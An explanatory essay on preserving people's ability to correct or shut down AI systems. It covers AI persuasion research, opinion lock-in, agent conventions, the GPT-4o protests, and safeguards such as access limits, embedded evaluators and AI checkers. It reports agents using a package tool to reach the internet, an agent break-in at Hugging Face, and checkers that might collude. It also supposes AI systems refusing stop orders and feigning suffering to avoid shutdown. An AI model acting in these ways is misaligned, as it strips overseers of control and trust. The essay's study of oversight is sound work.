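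An AI system's duty to refuse unlawful orders could conflict with people's ability to shut it down. Suppose a minister orders an agency's AI agents to stop, but they refuse because they interpret the law as requiring payments to continue. Designers could avoid most such conflicts by letting agents refuse to act but never refuse to stop. That rule would keep the minister in control, but it would also let a dictator shut down any agents that refused his orders and replace them with ones that obeyed.

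## When AI systems shape social norms

The victims of Robodebt and Horizon knew that something was wrong and kept objecting until somebody listened. In other cases, people may never try to intervene because they don't see the harm, regard it as normal, or think that stopping the system would be wrong. In the benefits agency, a claimant who loses her payments might conclude that she filled in the form badly. Officials who have watched the agents close hard-to-verify cases for years might think that this is how benefits work. If enough people come to feel this way, complaints will stop without the agency having to suppress them.

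### Power over what people want

The political theorist Steven Lukes described this kind of power in *Power: A Radical View* (1974). He thought the most effective use of power is to shape people's beliefs and desires so that they accept their position and have no grievance, and that earlier accounts had missed this. Political scientists had mostly looked for power in open disputes, where the stronger side wins. Critics had added that a group can also use power to keep an issue off the agenda, so that no dispute takes place.

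He drew on Matthew Crenson's study of two similarly polluted steel towns in Indiana. East Chicago passed a law against air pollution in 1949, but neighbouring Gary didn't pass one until 1962. U.S. Steel had built Gary and dominated its economy. For years the company didn't have to fight a pollution law, because hardly anyone proposed one.

A lack of complaints proves little by itself, since people may be content for good reasons. Lukes therefore wanted evidence that people would have thought or acted differently without the influence. Crenson could only compare towns, but an experiment can test this directly, because a control group shows what similar people think without an AI system's influence.

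The political scientist James Scott doubted that power changes people's desires so deeply. He argued that people under a powerful master often pretend to accept their position while complaining among themselves. If he is right, many silent people would support an intervention as soon as one looked possible, whereas people whose desires had changed would not.

### Persuasion

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with skilled human persuaders in four experiments with 6,923 participants. In three of the experiments, each participant rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a partner who argued for it, and then rated it again. Nobody told the participants whether the partner was human.

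The human persuaders were debaters, including four world champions, and had good reason to try hard. They chose the topics, spent about eight hours on paid research and competed for a top prize of £1,000. Most later tried again after two practice sessions against the AI that had beaten them. The shifts below are relative to a chat about a non-political topic.

| Persuader | Average shift (points out of 100) |
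|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Top performers in an online persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI systems | about 13 |

In the fourth experiment, participants could give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years increased the average gift by 6.6 pence, while the AI increased it by 21.3 pence.

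The AI systems seem to have won mainly by saying more. They replied almost instantly with 294 words on average, whereas the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to human speed and length, it only tied with the coached debaters, and its checkable claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12. Across all the groups, the number of claims a group made closely tracked how persuasive it was. Whether the claims were true made little difference to persuasion, and participants were largely unable to tell true claims from false ones.

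When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted the participants again in September 2026, typically ten months later, the AI systems' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. They could no longer detect the human persuaders' effect, and they detected no effect on a new decision about donating. A two-point shift from one 14-minute conversation is notable, but it won't transform anyone's values.

A temporary effect can matter a great deal if the decision comes soon. An official who has hours to decide whether to stop an AI system will probably ask the system to explain itself. It may give her dozens of claims, some of them false, that she has no time to check. If she decides to wait, changing her mind back months later won't help.

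### Suggestions while people write

A writing assistant's influence can be harder to notice than an argument because the assistant only offers to finish people's sentences. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 Americans to write a short post on whether social media is good for society. About a third wrote without help. The rest used an assistant built on the language model GPT-3 whose hidden instructions made it favour one side.

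Participants whose assistant favoured social media were about twice as likely as the unaided group to argue that it was good for society. In a survey afterwards, 45 per cent of them said they believed this themselves, compared with 35 per cent of the unaided group. The assistant that criticised social media had a similar effect in the other direction. Laziness explains only part of this, because participants wrote 63 per cent of their sentences entirely themselves, and even those who took their time shifted towards the assistant's view.

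Few of them noticed the slant. Only 10 per cent of the people who already agreed with the assistant said its suggestions were unbalanced, and even among those who disagreed, only 30 per cent said so.

Two later experiments, published in March 2026, used more contentious subjects, such as the death penalty and whether felons should vote. According to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*, participants who saw biased suggestions, including those who accepted none of them, moved almost half a point towards the AI's position on a five-point scale. A disclaimer like the one under ChatGPT's text box did not prevent this shift. The experiments had 2,582 participants in total, according to the abstract reproduced in beSpacific's *Biased AI writing assistants shift users' attitudes on societal issues; Synthetic Sources?*.

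*Reactive Writers* (2026) offers a plausible explanation. The writers in that study accepted only ideas they agreed with, but they could judge only the ideas the assistant presented. Something similar can happen when people aren't writing. In *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes* (2025), an experiment with 2,004 participants, a summary on a page of search results moved people's attitudes and their support for policies towards the position it took.

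In the writing experiments, the researchers deliberately made the assistants one-sided. In Jakesch and colleagues' study, independent raters found that 86 per cent of the full sentences the assistant suggested took the intended side. An ordinary assistant is presumably more balanced on most subjects, so its influence should be weaker, but it can still have a slant that nobody intended. Suppose the benefits agency's complaint form suggests endings for claimants' sentences, using a model trained on years of rejected complaints. When a woman types "My payments stopped because", the form might suggest "I did not send the right documents". She may delete this and still be less sure that the agency made the mistake.

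### When models learn from the people they influence

Language models learn from text that people write and from people's ratings of the models' answers. If the models also influence what people write and prefer, opinions can pass from people to models and back. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He et al., 2025) suggests that this feedback loop could entrench false beliefs in a whole population, without the force a regime would need to impose them.

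In the mathematical model, one AI system advises N − 1 people who are all estimating the same quantity. Each person keeps collecting evidence, tells the AI system what she believes, and hears back a combination of everyone's beliefs. She treats this as independent confirmation, although it partly reflects her own opinion. The AI system gives each person's belief a weight *a*, and each person gives the AI system's belief a weight *b*. A weight of 1 means taking the other's stated confidence at face value.

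Now suppose that everyone becomes slightly more confident for no good reason. The AI system adds up N − 1 of these increases, each multiplied by *a*, and every person takes over the total, multiplied by *b*. One trip around the loop therefore multiplies the original increase by

(N − 1) × a × b

If this number is greater than 1, the recycled confidence grows exponentially. Real evidence accumulates only at a steady rate, so early errors soon outweigh anything people learn later. Qiu and colleagues prove that the group then never settles on the truth, but always does if the number is below 1. With 100 people, weights of just over 0.1 are enough to push the number above 1.

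Lock-in is this easy only if the AI system treats its users as 100 separate witnesses and adds their confidence together. If it takes an average instead, *a* is 1/(N − 1) and the number above equals *b*, so lock-in would require people to give the AI system's opinion more than its face value. The theorem also doesn't establish how far from the truth the group ends up, and an error in the third decimal place would satisfy it.

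People defer to AI systems to some extent. In an experiment from *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, participants judged whether a set of 12 faces looked more happy or more sad, then saw an AI system's answer. They changed their answer about 33 per cent of the time when the AI disagreed with them, and almost never when it agreed.

Qiu and colleagues also simulated the loop with 100 language-model agents that consulted an authority about four political and social questions. The authority was another copy of the same model and received information only from the agents. The agents' varied opinions converged over 200 rounds, usually near one extreme. But the agents received no new evidence, and evidence would normally break such a loop.

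The closest thing to real-world evidence comes from about 838,000 conversations between ChatGPT models and 167,000 users of a free website. Qiu and colleagues measured how varied users' messages about morality, politics or religion were. The trend in variety turned downwards at each of the three model updates they could study. But over the whole year, variety fell among GPT-4 users and rose among users of the cheaper GPT-3.5. When they followed heavy users individually, all six measures pointed to a loss of variety, but only two of the results were statistically significant. Qiu and colleagues call the evidence preliminary and aren't certain why the drops occurred. An update could change what people use a model for without changing what they believe.

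The hypothesis seems most likely to hold for beliefs that are hardest to test against evidence. People who wrongly believe a bridge is sound will eventually see it fall, but no event will disprove the belief that claimants with missing documents deserve to lose their payments.

### Conventions among AI agents

Norms could also form among AI agents with no human involvement. Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, had groups of 24 language-model agents play a naming game. In each round, two randomly paired agents each picked a letter from a list of ten. They gained points if the letters matched and lost points otherwise. Each agent had access to its last five rounds but was not told that it belonged to a group.

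Every group agreed on a single letter, mostly within 15 rounds, and groups of up to 200 agents did so too. Some letters won much more often than others. This happened even when individual agents started with no preference, because small asymmetries in how they reacted to past successes and failures added up. Testing one agent at a time would therefore not have revealed which convention the group would adopt.

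The researchers then added a few agents that always used a different letter. Once this minority was large enough, the entire group switched to its letter. How large it had to be depended on the model and on the existing convention, since a letter the group tended to favour was harder to replace. In comparable experiments with people, about a quarter of the group was enough. Estimates of the share needed in real societies range from 0.3 to 40 per cent.

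Many working habits are nearly as arbitrary as the choice of a letter, although agents lose nothing by agreeing on a letter, and real agents have instructions that would limit how far they could drift. The agents in the benefits agency have to decide how long to wait for a reply before they treat a claim as withdrawn, and they might settle on ten days without anyone having chosen that number. New staff would learn the ten-day rule as the agency's normal practice. Someone who controlled enough of the agents could change it to five days, and each agent would still pass an individual inspection.

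Tipping points also help people who want to correct a bad norm. *The emergence of consensus* notes that attitudes to unmarried couples and same-sex relationships have changed within decades, and that such shifts are often fast. A convention can look permanent until a committed minority overturns it, but people are less likely to form that minority if each of them discusses her doubts only with an AI system.

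### What people hand over in conversation

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of lost independence in 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude from one week in December 2025. They call a conversation disempowering if it leads a person to form false beliefs about reality, make value judgements that aren't really hers, or act against her values. Because a transcript rarely shows what someone truly values, they mostly measured whether a conversation had the potential to be disempowering.

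Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, in which Claude confirmed delusions or made things up, occurred in 0.076 per cent of conversations, or about one in 1,300. At 100 million conversations a day, that would still be 76,000 a day. Moderate or severe potential was far more common in conversations about relationships and lifestyle (about 8 per cent) than in those about software development (below 1 per cent).

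Some users asked Claude whether they were a good person or whether their partner was abusive, and Claude gave a definite verdict. Others sent romantic messages exactly as Claude had written them. A few came back and said they regretted it, giving reasons such as "it wasn't me".

Users rated such conversations more favourably than average, so a company that trains its models on ratings may encourage the behaviour rather than correct it. In rated conversations, the potential for disempowerment also appeared to rise between late 2024 and late 2025. Sharma and colleagues don't know why, and the kind of people who leave ratings may have changed.

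Another Claude model did the classifying. Its ratings were within one level of a human's more than 95 per cent of the time, but that is a lenient test on a scale with only four levels. The study shows where norms could change, since people already ask AI systems questions about right and wrong that they might once have taken to a friend or a priest. But it looked at individuals, so it doesn't show that norms have changed.

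### The protests over GPT-4o

On 7 August 2025 OpenAI released GPT-5 and removed its older models from ChatGPT, including GPT-4o. Many users were upset. Some had come to think of GPT-4o as a friend or partner, and they found its successor cold. They campaigned under the slogan "#keep4o", and within days OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying subscribers.

Some users campaigned to keep GPT-4o's warmth, a trait close to the one that others blamed for serious harm. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update that made the model flatter users and agree with nearly anything. Later that year, several families sued the company, alleging that conversations with GPT-4o had contributed to suicides.

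In January 2026 OpenAI announced that it would permanently retire the model from ChatGPT, saying that only 0.1 per cent of users still chose it on a given day. More protests and petitions followed, but this time the company went ahead, on 13 February.

The users' campaign delayed the withdrawal by six months but did not prevent it. The withdrawal was a commercial decision about a product with several substitutes, not an authority's attempt to stop a dangerous system, and users objected for ordinary reasons, as people do when a favourite programme is cancelled. Even so, a small and devoted group made a company reverse itself within days. A government that ordered the shutdown of a system that tens of millions of people regarded as a friend could expect much stronger opposition, and in a democracy that opposition might win.

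### Whether a shutdown could wrong the system

Some users who defended GPT-4o thought OpenAI was harming the model as well as them. Few researchers believe that current systems can clearly be harmed, but *Taking AI Welfare Seriously* (2024), by Robert Long, Jeff Sebo and colleagues, argues that there is a realistic possibility that some AI systems will soon be conscious or have interests of their own, and that companies should prepare for it. Others think consciousness requires a living body, or that a system trained on human writing would describe feelings whether or not it had any.

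How a shutdown would affect such a system depends on its interests. If the harm lies in ceasing to exist, operators can stop the system but keep its weights so they can restart it later. In November 2025, Anthropic promised to preserve the weights of its released models for as long as the company exists. If the harm lies in frustrating what the system wants, even a pause might harm it, and retraining it to want something else might be worse. A system that suffers while it runs would be better off if operators stopped it.

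An emergency shutdown could still be permissible if the AI system deserved moral consideration. People have full moral status, and the law still allows police to restrain a violent person and doctors to quarantine an infectious one. In the earlier formula, the system's interests would add to C, the cost of stopping it, so an official would need to be more certain before acting. If each running copy counted separately, a million copies might add a great deal to C.

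Yoshua Bengio has warned against granting AI systems rights, because people might then no longer be allowed to shut them down. Defenders of AI welfare can answer that people have often denied the interests of others when it was convenient. Both sides have poor evidence, since the most obvious source is what the systems say about themselves. A system with a reason to keep running would also have a reason to claim that it suffers, and a developer who wanted to avoid the question could train its models to deny suffering.

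### How far the effects might go

Political persuasion campaigns have often achieved less than their funders hoped. Guzman Piedrahita, Banerjee and colleagues note in *AI Poses Risks to Democratic and Social Systems* that the media's direct influence on opinions has historically been modest and that fears about online filter bubbles have proved exaggerated. People hear from relatives, colleagues, newspapers and rival AI systems, and these influences often conflict. Persuasion experiments mostly remove this competition. Researchers also pay participants for their attention, which campaigners usually cannot do.

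People may talk to an AI system every day, though, whereas the participants in these studies usually had one or a few sessions. If one conversation a month shifted someone's opinion by 13 points, half of any shift faded within a month, and the shifts simply added up, then after a year her opinion would be about 26 points from where it began just after each conversation and about 13 points just before the next. Nobody has tested whether the effects of repeated conversations add up, and each conversation may well have less effect than the last.

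Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues worry less that AI will change people's opinions than that it will influence which problems people discuss and how they describe them. Rivals can attack a newspaper's slant because it is public, but conversations with an AI system are private, and millions of people can receive the same slant with nothing to compare it with. Competing sources will therefore probably correct an AI system's influence less reliably than a newspaper's. The researchers also accept that AI could reduce polarisation by explaining opposing views in terms that each person finds convincing.

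It is also hard to say which changes of mind are bad. AI systems can talk people into conspiracy theories, but they can also show people evidence that leads them to give up such beliefs, which is a change for the better. Lukes faced the same difficulty, because an observer who says that power has shaped people's desires against their interests must judge what their real interests are, and may only be substituting her own. A test based on regret, like the one in the Claude study, avoids this problem but misses people whose standards have changed so much that they have no regrets.

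One partial test is whether people would still endorse their new opinion if they knew how they had acquired it. The writing assistants look worse on this test than the debating systems, because most users did not realise that the suggestions were slanted. Another test is whether the influence depends on the truth. In Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, false claims persuaded about as well as true ones. An AI system that argues for a correct view may therefore do no harm today, but it could have persuaded the same people about as readily of a wrong one.

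## Ways to keep the capacity to intervene

The minister lost much of her ability to correct the benefits agency before the AI agents had wrongly closed any cases. Her ministry had authorized them to stop payments, dismissed the caseworkers and set no date for reviewing the arrangement. Most proposals for preserving human control are about making such decisions differently while people still can.

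### Limits on what a system can touch

Researchers don't agree on which abilities would let an AI system escape human control, or on how strong those abilities would have to be. Stix and colleagues therefore suggest managing three things that people can already see and restrict:

- Deployment context is the task together with its setting. A system that transcribes documents in a military archive is less dangerous than one that helps the same army choose targets.
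- Affordances are a system's means of affecting the world, such as an e-mail account or an internet connection.
- Permissions are what it may do with those means. It might be allowed to read posts on a social media site but not to publish any.

People could give AI systems only the access each task needs and rule out some uses, such as direct control of nuclear weapons, however useful they might be. At the benefits agency, the agents might approve claims and send money, but only a person could end someone's benefits. Wrongful cutoffs would then happen more slowly, and responders would have fewer credentials to cancel. An official who had to confirm thousands of cutoffs a day might still approve them without reading them.

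These limits weaken as systems become more capable. Stix and colleagues advise considering every action that a piece of access makes possible, but OpenAI gave its agents a way to fetch software packages, and the agents used it as a route to the internet. A much more capable system would find more such routes than people could list, and it might persuade people to give it more access. Its owners also give up more by keeping the restrictions as it becomes more useful.

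Stix and colleagues expect society to reach a "state of vulnerability", in which an AI system has, or could get, enough ability and access to cause a loss of control once something triggers it. The trigger could be misalignment or an ordinary malfunction. For example, some early GPT models explained the word "distribute" when asked about a rare string of characters. Even if alignment were solved, faults of this sort could still occur in a system that ran a power grid.

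Stix and colleagues conclude that a loss of control would then almost certainly happen sooner or later, because nobody can guarantee that a system will never malfunction. This doesn't follow, because the total risk depends on how the yearly risk changes. If the chance is 1 per cent every year, it adds up to about 63 per cent over a century. But if it starts at 1 per cent and people halve it each year, the total never reaches 2 per cent. The outcome therefore depends on whether safeguards improve faster than the systems' abilities and access grow. Their advice fits this better than their conclusion does. They recommend layers of safeguards and ready emergency plans to keep the danger suspended indefinitely, with a fresh assessment whenever a system or its access changes.

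### People who can take over

In December 2015, hackers broke into three Ukrainian electricity companies and opened circuit breakers by remote control, while operators watched the cursors on their screens move by themselves. About 225,000 customers lost power. Staff drove to the substations, closed the breakers by hand, and restored power within about six hours. They could do this because the equipment still had manual controls and they knew how to use them.

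To be able to intervene, people need training in using the controls as well as access to them. On 1 June 2009, ice blocked the speed sensors of Air France Flight 447 over the Atlantic, and the autopilot disconnected. The two co-pilots at the controls had no in-flight training in flying the aircraft manually at high altitude. They stalled it, and it hit the sea less than four and a half minutes after the autopilot disconnected, killing all 228 people on board.

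In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014), Stephen Casner and colleagues tested which skills fade by having 16 airline pilots fly a Boeing 747 simulator with varying amounts of automation. The pilots' instrument scanning and manual control were rusty but mostly intact. They had more trouble keeping track of their position without a map display, working out what to do next and recognising failed instruments. If the same is true of office work, former caseworkers would still know how to enter a payment after five years, but might no longer be able to judge a difficult claim.

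A substitute mainly helps with the decision to intervene, because it reduces the harm of stopping. It needn't be as good as the AI system, since it only has to prevent serious harm until people repair or replace that system. The benefits agency could keep a list of last month's payments for its bank to send again. Some people would get too much and new claimants would get nothing at first, but people already on the list could still pay their rent. If this reduced the harm of stopping from 50 to 5 in the earlier example, the minister could act on a 5 per cent suspicion instead of waiting until she was more than 50 per cent sure.

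The ministry could also have people handle a random 2 per cent of cases, or 180,000 of the nine million. If one caseworker can handle 600 cases, this would take 300 caseworkers. They would stay in practice and give the minister information that doesn't come from the agents. If the agents closed twice as large a share of their cases as the caseworkers did, she would have a reason to investigate.

Substitutes work even if no one understands the AI system. But they can replace less of a system's work as it takes on more tasks that people could never do. Staff can close a few hundred breakers by hand, but they could not balance a grid that relied on an AI system to coordinate millions of household batteries from second to second. A ministry looking for savings will also be tempted to cut 300 people whose work the agents can do more cheaply.

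### Delegation that runs out

Ancient Rome could appoint a dictator in an emergency, with full authority for up to six months, but only to preserve the existing order. Cincinnatus, appointed in 458 BC, dealt with a military crisis in 16 days and resigned. In *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (2026), Tony Rost, who directs an organisation that studies AI governance, says he thinks the office worked because the dictator was only somewhat more powerful than the people around him, lived among them and had a reputation to lose. The limit failed once a dictator had an army that would keep him in office. Sulla took the post without a time limit in 82 BC, and Julius Caesar held it for life from 44 BC.

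With an expiry date, the agents' permission to close cases ends unless somebody renews it, for example every three months. Somebody then has to justify renewing the permission, whereas without an expiry date the minister has to justify stopping the agents. Renewal can become a formality, though. When 16 surveillance powers in the USA PATRIOT Act were due to expire, Congress made 14 of them permanent in 2006. The minister would probably renew too if letting the permission lapse meant that no one got paid, so an expiry date needs to be paired with another working way to handle the cases.

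Delegation is easiest to reverse while few people rely on it. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that the company let some staff use a model trained for long tasks, found kinds of failure that its tests had missed, and paused access while it built new tests. The pause delayed only OpenAI's own work. Introducing a system office by office would preserve the option to pause for longer than switching a whole country over at once.

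How the expiry is enforced matters a great deal when the system is far more capable than people. If a credential stops working on a fixed date, no one has to confront the system, but a legal deadline requires officials who can enforce it. In both cases, a person decides whether to renew, and the system may be very good at persuading her.

### Evaluators inside AI companies

Outside evaluators have mostly tested models through external interfaces before release, and could not see how the companies used models internally. The break-in at Hugging Face began during such internal use. On 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei promised to let independent evaluators work inside Anthropic with access like an employee's, and Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, promised the same. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, published nine days later, recommended that such assessments be continuous,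 with detailed public reports at least every quarter and a clear route for raising urgent concerns.

The companies were slower to agree on what evaluators could publish. Two people familiar with the talks said both companies were still seeking strict editorial control on 5 October, according to Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews, a fight over what*. Anthropic said this did not describe all its discussions, and OpenAI said it wanted only to redact confidential information.

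Anthropic has since come close to keeping its promise with one evaluator. According to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic can't veto their findings. It can demand narrow redactions, but METR may dispute these in public.

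OpenAI's agreements, announced on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, are more limited. The table combines OpenAI's terms, quoted by the commentator thezvi in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, with those in Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

| Evaluator at OpenAI | Subject | Main limit |
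|---|---|---|
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in the largest reinforcement learning run | Narrower than the survey METR had proposed |
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developers | Six people for four months |
| Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks, and no public results on internal-only models |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Findings go mainly to OpenAI's researchers |

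Apollo's staff may speak freely only with employees whom OpenAI has approved. They can publish what an employee tells them only if OpenAI formally confirms it or they verify it independently, although they may say when OpenAI has declined to confirm something. None of the evaluators can read OpenAI's internal messages, according to a researcher quoted in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). OpenAI replied that no standards for such work exist yet, that evaluators can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements.

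thezvi welcomes the agreements but concludes that they fall well short of Altman's promise, partly because nobody will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules. The terms support that conclusion. The omission is serious because California sued OpenAI the same week, alleging that its culture put growth ahead of safety, as ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports.

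Employees may also be afraid to talk. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that OpenAI dismissed three employees, saying they had broken its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believe they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes.

Anthropic named Accenture, its partner in a joint business group, as its first embedded evaluator and will pay it directly for the work. This is a weak point, because an evaluator that depends on a company's business has a reason to judge it leniently. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* mentions an open letter in which evaluators argued against such commercial ties.

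Independent evaluators have found problems that the companies missed. In May, METR (2026) concluded that Anthropic's February report on the risks of automated research did not adequately support its own conclusion. In October, staff from METR and Redwood Research reported finding several new weaknesses in OpenAI's system for monitoring its agents after testing it for three weeks.

Evaluators make it more likely that somebody notices harm, but they cannot order a company to stop. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedded evaluations "may not amount to much" if the findings have little influence on the companies' decisions. Public reports can put pressure on a company, and a regulator with the power to issue an emergency shutdown order could act on them. Both depend on the evaluators being able to tell what the AI system is doing.

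### AI systems that check other AI systems

AI systems could help evaluators keep up because they can read as fast as other AI systems write, but they aren't yet dependable. Ryan Greenblatt, one of the three investigators of the Hugging Face break-in, wrote that the AI agents' analyses were often "missing key details, wrong, overconfident, or really hard to understand", according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). Better models may fix this, but even more accurate AI checkers could share the faults of the systems they check.

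Suppose two checkers each miss 10 harmful actions in 100. If their mistakes are independent, only one action in 100 gets past both. If the second checker also misses half of the actions the first one misses, five get past both. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Elliot Kim and colleagues found that on one set of questions, when two models both answered wrongly, they gave the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time. Two models guessing among the three wrong answers to a four-option question would agree a third of the time. The more accurate models had highly correlated errors, even when they came from different companies.

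Human programmers have the same problem. In 1986, John Knight and Nancy Leveson had 27 programmers at two universities write the same program separately, then ran all the versions on a million test cases. The versions failed on the same cases far more often than they would have by chance. Some inputs were hard, and people working alone made similar mistakes on them.

Another danger is collusion. A checker might recognise a harmful action but decide not to report it, either because it shares the other system's aims or because the two have found a way to bargain. The agents at Hugging Face organised themselves without being asked, but they were all on the same side of the test, so the break-in doesn't show whether a checker would join a system it had been told to report.

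Companies can reduce shared faults by using checkers from different developers, and they can measure a checker by planting known problems for it to find. These methods should work well while people can tell a good report from a bad one. With a far more capable system, people could plant only the kinds of problem they had thought of. If two checkers disagreed about something that no person understood, people would have no good way to choose between them. AI checkers would help more with noticing harm than with deciding what to do about it.

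### A slower pace

All these safeguards take time to build, while the systems they are meant for keep improving. In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), METR concluded that agents inside four leading companies could plausibly have started small unauthorised operations, though not highly robust ones. It expected such operations to become much more robust within months, and tentatively planned its next assessment for late in the year. If passing a law and training inspectors took two years, Anthropic would make 3.8 years' worth of progress at the old pace in that time, based on METR's estimate that progress there is now 1.9 times as fast.

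Amodei called for a "slower pace" in the September essay that contained his promise about evaluators. Rost mentions a statement with more than 133,000 signatories that goes further, calling for international action against uncontrolled development of superintelligence. A slowdown gives people more time to prepare for every step of an intervention, though it doesn't directly protect any of them. It is also the only proposal here that limits the capability gap, so it doesn't have to work against a system already far more capable than its overseers.

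Slowing down has drawbacks. If AI would have helped find a treatment, patients wait longer for it. A company that slows down alone may only lose its place to a less careful rival, and a country may fear the same. President Trump has praised the companies' "self-policing" and signalled that he will let them set the pace. The extra time also helps only if people use it to preserve their capacity to intervene. If the benefits ministry spent two extra years dismissing the rest of its caseworkers, it would end up in a worse position.

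### Domination by a benevolent system

People under the power of a far more capable system could have reason to object even if it never did anything wrong. In *Republicanism* (1997), the philosopher Philip Pettit argues that people are unfree if somebody else can interfere in their lives at will, even if that person never does. A slave whose master is kind may spend his whole life doing as he likes, but only because the master lets him, so he has to keep the master in a good mood. Pettit calls this condition domination. A law can restrict people without dominating them if they share control over those who make it.

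If the agents in the benefits agency paid everyone correctly and on time, but no minister, court or voter could overrule them, nobody would lose money. On Pettit's view, all nine million claimants would still be dominated, because they would depend on the agents continuing to behave well. People who care only about results could dismiss this only if they knew that the agents would keep behaving well after every update and in every emergency, because nobody could put things right if the agents stopped.

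Critics object that Pettit's standard is impossible to meet. Thomas Simpson argues in *The Impossibility of Republican Freedom* (2017) that enough people acting together could always overpower any individual, so everyone is always dominated. One answer is that a crowd of strangers has no common will and would struggle to form one. That answer is much weaker for thousands of copies of one AI model, which could coordinate far more easily.

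### Rost's six conditions

Rost draws on Pettit and other political theorists for six conditions that any acceptable authority should meet. He applies them to an imagined AI system that is far more capable than any human institution and governs one limited area. To make the case an easy one, he assumes that the system at least tries to do its job, that people have the legal right to suspend it, and that its mandate needs regular renewal.

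| Condition | What it requires | Result under an extreme gap |
|---|---|---|
| Legitimacy | Citizens can understand and assess the reasons for decisions | Fails; needs new political theory |
| Non-domination | Citizens can effectively contest decisions | Fails; needs new political theory |
| Subsidiarity | The system handles only what lower levels of government cannot | Fails; better institutions might repair it |
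| Resilience | Government still works if the system fails | Fails; better institutions might repair it |
| Accountability | Overseers can inspect, question and penalise the system | Depends on technical progress |
| Corrigibility | People can correct it or shut it down | Depends on technical progress |

Subsidiarity fails because a system that does one job well attracts other jobs. Legislatures may voluntarily give it new areas, a crisis may push it past its mandate, and the boundaries between areas are vague. Courts could enforce the boundaries, and governments could agree on crisis rules in advance. Resilience fails because everything depends on one system. Several systems that check one another might help if they don't share the same faults.

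The other two failures come from the gap itself. Sometimes people can't follow a decision simply because a company keeps its software secret, as with COMPAS, which American courts have used in sentencing and bail decisions. Rost calls this opacity, and disclosure or better tools for examining AI models could fix it. Incomprehensibility would remain even with everything disclosed, if no human could follow the reasoning. The usual ways to protect non-domination against an overbearing institution are to replace its officials or narrow its powers, but neither makes citizens better able to contest the decisions of something that far outthinks them.

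People can often check an answer they couldn't have found, so the problem of understanding may be less absolute than Rost makes it look. Finding two numbers that multiply to 8,051 takes some effort, but anyone can confirm that 83 times 97 is right. Similarly, citizens could judge whether the power stays on or the pensions arrive without understanding how the system does it, though they could not judge a plan whose effects appear in 40 years. Rost himself suggests confining such a system to areas where people can assess the results.

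### Why separate checks fail together

A central bank publishes its minutes, answers questions from legislators and has leaders whom politicians can replace. If the minutes are vague, a good committee can still ask hard questions. If three such checks work independently and each catches a serious mistake 80 per cent of the time, all three will miss it less than 1 per cent of the time.

But each of these checks requires somebody who can judge the bank's work without relying on the bank's word. Legislators have economists on their staff, so they usually can. With a far more capable AI system, perhaps nobody could. The published reasons would then mean little, the committee couldn't tell a good answer from a bad one, and politicians wouldn't know when to replace the system. If the three checks always fail together, they miss 20 per cent of serious mistakes, the same as one check alone. Rost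 argues that legitimacy, accountability and non-domination all fail together because they depend on the same ability to judge.

In the Post Office Horizon scandal, managers and courts relied on the same faulty software, which suggests that checks can fail together even when no superhuman intelligence is involved. Keeping separate sources of evidence, such as cases that people handle without AI, should help as long as people can understand the evidence.

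### The comparison with human experts

People already rely on experts and institutions whose decisions they can't fully understand. Few patients could check a surgeon's decisions, and most voters couldn't explain how a central bank sets interest rates. They judge by results and reputation, and they are often right to. If relying on human experts in this way is acceptable, relying on AI systems in the same way might be too.

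Rost takes up a version of this argument from the philosopher Joseph Raz, who held that an authority is legitimate if following it helps people do what they already have reason to do. People don't need to understand the authority's reasoning, but they need to be able to judge its record. A central bank's record is fairly easy to judge when a separate office measures inflation. An AI system that ran much of the economy might affect both the results and the measurements, and people would have little idea what would have happened without it.

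Human experts can also be checked by other people who understand their work. A patient who doubts her surgeon can ask another one, and if he has been negligent, a third can testify against him. The surgeon can lose his licence, and his authority is limited to medical care. The comparison between AI and human experts therefore holds quite well for a system that reads X-rays, because doctors can compare its findings with later biopsies. It gets weaker as a system takes on more areas of life and fewer people can contradict it.

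A sceptic could object that Rost assumes his conclusion, because he starts with a system that people can't understand and then finds that it fails tests of understanding. Rost answers that the same six conditions give mixed results for existing institutions. That shows that the conditions are reasonable, but not that any real system will be so far beyond people, and his conclusion depends on a gap of that size.

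Children come closest to living under such a gap. A small child can't judge whether her parents are treating her well, and she couldn't stop them if they weren't. Other adults, such as teachers, doctors and judges, protect her. They are as capable as her parents and can overrule them. If people lived under a far more capable AI system, only other AI systems could protect them in this way, and people might be unable to tell whether those systems were doing so.
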